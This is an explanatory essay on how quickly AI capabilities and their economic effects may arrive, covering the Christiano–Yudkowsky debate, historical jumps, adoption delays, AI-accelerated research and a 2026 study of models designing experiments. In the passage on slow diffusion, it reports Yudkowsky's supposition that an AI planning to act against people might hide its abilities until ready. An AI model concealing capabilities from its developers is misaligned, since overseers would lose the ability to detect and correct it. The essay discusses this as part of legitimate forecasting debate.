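Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, have had the best-known debate on this question. Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output now grows 2.8% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so if he is right, everyone would see extraordinary growth before the fastest changes came.

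Christiano expects gradual change mainly because anyone who can build a remarkable machine could have built a slightly worse one earlier, and it would also have been valuable. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gives a fast change about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky answers that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, and nobody had used a slightly worse nuclear bomb before 1945. His favourite example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spacecraft.

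Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make tools, so small changes could still improve those abilities enormously. AI companies, he argues, do try to make their systems useful, so they would not leave such easy improvements unused for long. Yudkowsky points out that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. Selection for skills such as chipping hand axes and outwitting each other produced brains general enough to build a nuclear plant.

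Language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Training to predict text produced skills that nobody had separately trained for, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But several weaker, still useful models came before today's, as Christiano would expect. Today's models are also unevenly general, since models that prove famous theorems fail at tax work.

Much of the debate was about which earlier events AI resembles. Yudkowsky's examples include nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, and Christiano's include the Industrial Revolution, chess programs and ships. The choice of examples can make either sudden or gradual progress look likely, and even a single example can support both. The *Great Eastern*, a ship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend if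 we expect ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we extend the accelerating curve that warships were following.

It is more useful to ask what caused the jumps and whether AI has the same causes. For nuclear weapons, Grace lists a new source of energy, a huge increase in spending, a threshold (the minimum mass for a chain reaction), and late discovery, since scientists understood the possibility only once it was already worth pursuing on a large scale. AI has had the increase in spending but not the late discovery, because companies have been selling and improving language models for years. That makes a jump without warning less likely, but it does not rule out a threshold.

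Christiano also attributes apparent jumps such as AlphaGo to low investment, which meant that intermediate steps were skipped. He expected fewer jumps once companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. They now invest that much, and the capabilities index has risen without any one model jumping years ahead, which is probably the best evidence for his view so far.

The two also bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave slightly higher odds of an early win. Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but because the two had given similar odds, the result is only weak evidence about their larger disagreement.

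### When steady progress crosses a threshold

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes got faster for another 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, and when one had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

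Something similar could happen with jobs. Suppose a job has 500 steps, an AI agent gets 1% of steps wrong and never corrects its mistakes, and its error rate halves every year.

| Years from now | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.125% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 73% |

The agent goes from nearly useless to finishing most attempts in three years, although its error rate falls at a constant pace. If the error rate halved every three months, the same change would take nine months. How sudden the change feels therefore depends on how fast the error rate falls.

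In a whole economy, these changes would be spread out over time, because jobs differ in length and in how much damage a mistake does. AI Impacts also argues that people can usually use a new machine for part of a job before it can do all of it. This has happened in radiology, but a taxi can't go driverless until the machine can do all of the driving.

AI could become able to do many jobs at about the same time if it lacks the same ability for all of them. Today's models are excellent at solving stated problems but poor at working out what information is missing, and a great deal of office work needs both. If one new method supplied the second ability, progress in accounting, law and management could look sudden, even though the models' other skills had been improving for years. Nobody knows whether models lack one such ability or dozens.

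Yudkowsky thinks smooth measures are of little use here. We can't tell from a model's falling error in predicting text when it will be able to design a weapon, though we could find that point on the curve afterwards. Christiano replies that Yudkowsky should choose a measure that does matter, such as revenue or the number of jobs done, and Christiano will predict gradual change in that instead. This is a fair challenge, but revenue and jobs may lag behind what the technology can do, because they also depend on people adopting it.

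### From ability to effects

If a laboratory built AGI tomorrow, most organisations would still need time to put it to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The guide argues that institutions therefore have many opportunities to control what happens, and that this is true even of AI that improves itself.

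Electricity in factories is the standard comparison. A steam engine once powered all of a factory's machines through a central shaft. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, which hardly raised productivity. Antoine Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarises work by the economic historian Paul David, explains that the real gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then remove the heavy overhead shafts, build lighter single-storey factories, and arrange the machines in the order they were used. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* dates the visible productivity gains to nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station.

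Companies that add a chatbot to their old procedures may be like the factories that kept the shaft, which would help explain why surveys in early 2026 found so little effect on productivity. Benchmark scores can hide this problem. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work.

But the delays aren't fixed. According to the IMF (2025), productivity gains from information technology came faster and were larger than those from steam, though they seemed disappointing at the time. Software also spreads without new buildings, so a company can offer a new model to a billion people in a day. A factory owner switching to electricity had to buy motors and often a new factory.

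AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can rewrite old software, move records into a new system, and draft training material for staff. Suppose a hospital needs 12 years of planning, programming and training to reorganise around a new technology, plus 8 years of construction, trials and approvals. If AI made the planning, programming and training ten times faster, the total would fall from 20 years to 9.2. Even if AI did that work instantly, the reorganisation would still take 8 years. The Swedish mammography researchers, for example, had to follow patients for two years no matter how quickly they could analyse the data.

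*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may come gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic seems right, because slow adoption of today's AI is good evidence about institutions but only weak evidence about AI that could do most of the adoption work itself.

The case for slow diffusion is also weaker where AI can have effects without anyone's permission. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that self-driving cars might still not be on general sale when AI destroys the world, since regulators can delay only the cars. Yudkowsky adds that a system planning to act against people might hide its abilities until it was ready, so economic figures would show no sign of the danger. This assumes a system with both the motive and the skill to deceive its developers, but slow adoption by hospitals and banks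 would not protect against such a system.

Diffusion is hardly an obstacle inside the companies that build AI. They get the newest models first, their staff know how to use them, and they can change their own procedures. If AI speeds up AI research, it can do so years before most other organisations have adapted to it.

### When AI does the research

People did nearly all the research in machine learning's first forty years, so the pace of that period reflects how fast people work. Yudkowsky once put this point to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating trends in computing, in a partly hypothetical argument about chips. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. It would be strange if such minds still needed a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips, just because people had. (Factories and experiments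 would still take time, so research would not speed up a million times.)

Christiano accepts that AI will speed up AI research, but expects AI that is mediocre at this research to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that a feedback loop can change abruptly even when its parts change smoothly. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, neutrons release more neutrons. If 1,000 neutrons each produce 0.999 on average in the next generation, almost none remain after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, there are about 22 million.

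AI research differs from this because people steadily supply it with ideas, so it wouldn't die out below the threshold. Suppose every improvement made by people allows AI to make *r* further improvements of the same size, each of which leads to another *r*, and so on. Counting the original, each improvement made by people then produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … improvements, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1.

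| *r* | Total improvements for each one made by people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In this simple model, both of them are partly right. AI visibly raises the output of human researchers to two and then five times its original level over a period of years, as Christiano expects. But if *r* rises by 0.1 a year, the multiplier takes five years to go from 1 to 2 and another four to reach 10, then grows without limit within the following year. A company that had seen AI double its research output might reasonably, but wrongly, expect slow gains to continue.

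Real values of *r* could also fall, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Astral Codex Ten mentions research suggesting that many sciences need an exponentially growing number of researchers to maintain a constant rate of discovery. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything, so a loop is not enough by itself to predict an explosion.

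*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is one of the most direct measurements of how good AI has become at part of this work. It tested 20 models on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours per attempt. The study also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

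A model's multiplier is the amount of computing an expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, or about 16-fold a year. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

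Final scores improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's final score, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The two trends can differ this much because research often has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that always scores 11% higher reaches 1.0 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4 even though its final result is only 11% better. Saving three quarters of the computing is a real gain for a laboratory short of chips. But if AGI depends on results that people could not reach even with more time, the slower trend is more relevant.

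Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions, and it found none with a main component that was new to the literature. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. None of the human experts' submissions had a new main component either, so the problems may not have needed one. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them measured how much scores varied by chance before trusting a small improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

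The tasks left out a large part of a researcher's job, because every problem came with a clear goal and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, but we would expect a fall if models depend on clear goals.

The test also didn't measure the ability to choose which problems are worth working on. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated their test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and another scored below it. These results give no sign that this kind of judgement is improving as quickly as experiment design,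 though the experts may not always be right.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into an existing model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. The model's chance that better experimental judgement alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend will continue and that research on thousands of chips will speed up as much as small experiments on one. The fast trend covers less than a year. Warship sizes in the 1860s also followed a curve that seemed to be heading for infinity, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

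Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck. If models design better experiments, each chip becomes more useful, but a company may still wait weeks for a large experiment to finish. More chips let it run more experiments at once, but experiments run at the same time can't build on each other's results. However, Jaffe and Sherburn's best model cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a laboratory could spend much more on each problem. In a smaller test, making an older model think longer between experiments seemed to improve its multiplier.

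### What would favour each side

Christiano's prediction about world output is precise, but we may learn whether it is right too late for it to serve as a warning. Several years of growth near 19% would strongly support it. If AI could do nearly every intellectual task while the economy was still growing at 3%, that would fit Yudkowsky's view better, though slow adoption could produce the same pattern.

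Testing AI agents on whole jobs could show sooner whether AGI will come gradually. If agents become reliable at tax work one year, legal work the next and management some years later, AGI is coming in separate steps. If scores in unrelated professions all rise within a few months of one new method, the agents probably lacked a single ability that all those jobs require, and the remaining jobs could follow quickly.

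In AI research, a steeper trend in final scores would be more worrying than further savings in computing, especially if models began to invent methods and choose good problems without a clear score to guide them. If spending on chips slowed but capabilities kept improving at the same rate, better research by AI would probably be making up for the missing hardware. If progress slowed with the spending, computing power would still be the limit, and the feedback loop would be weaker than the three-month doubling suggests.

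We can test Narayanan and Kapoor's view by looking at how long organisations take to change once agents can do a whole job reliably. Electricity would prove a good comparison if hospitals and banks still needed decades, but not if many of them reorganised within two or three years, with agents doing most of the planning and programming.
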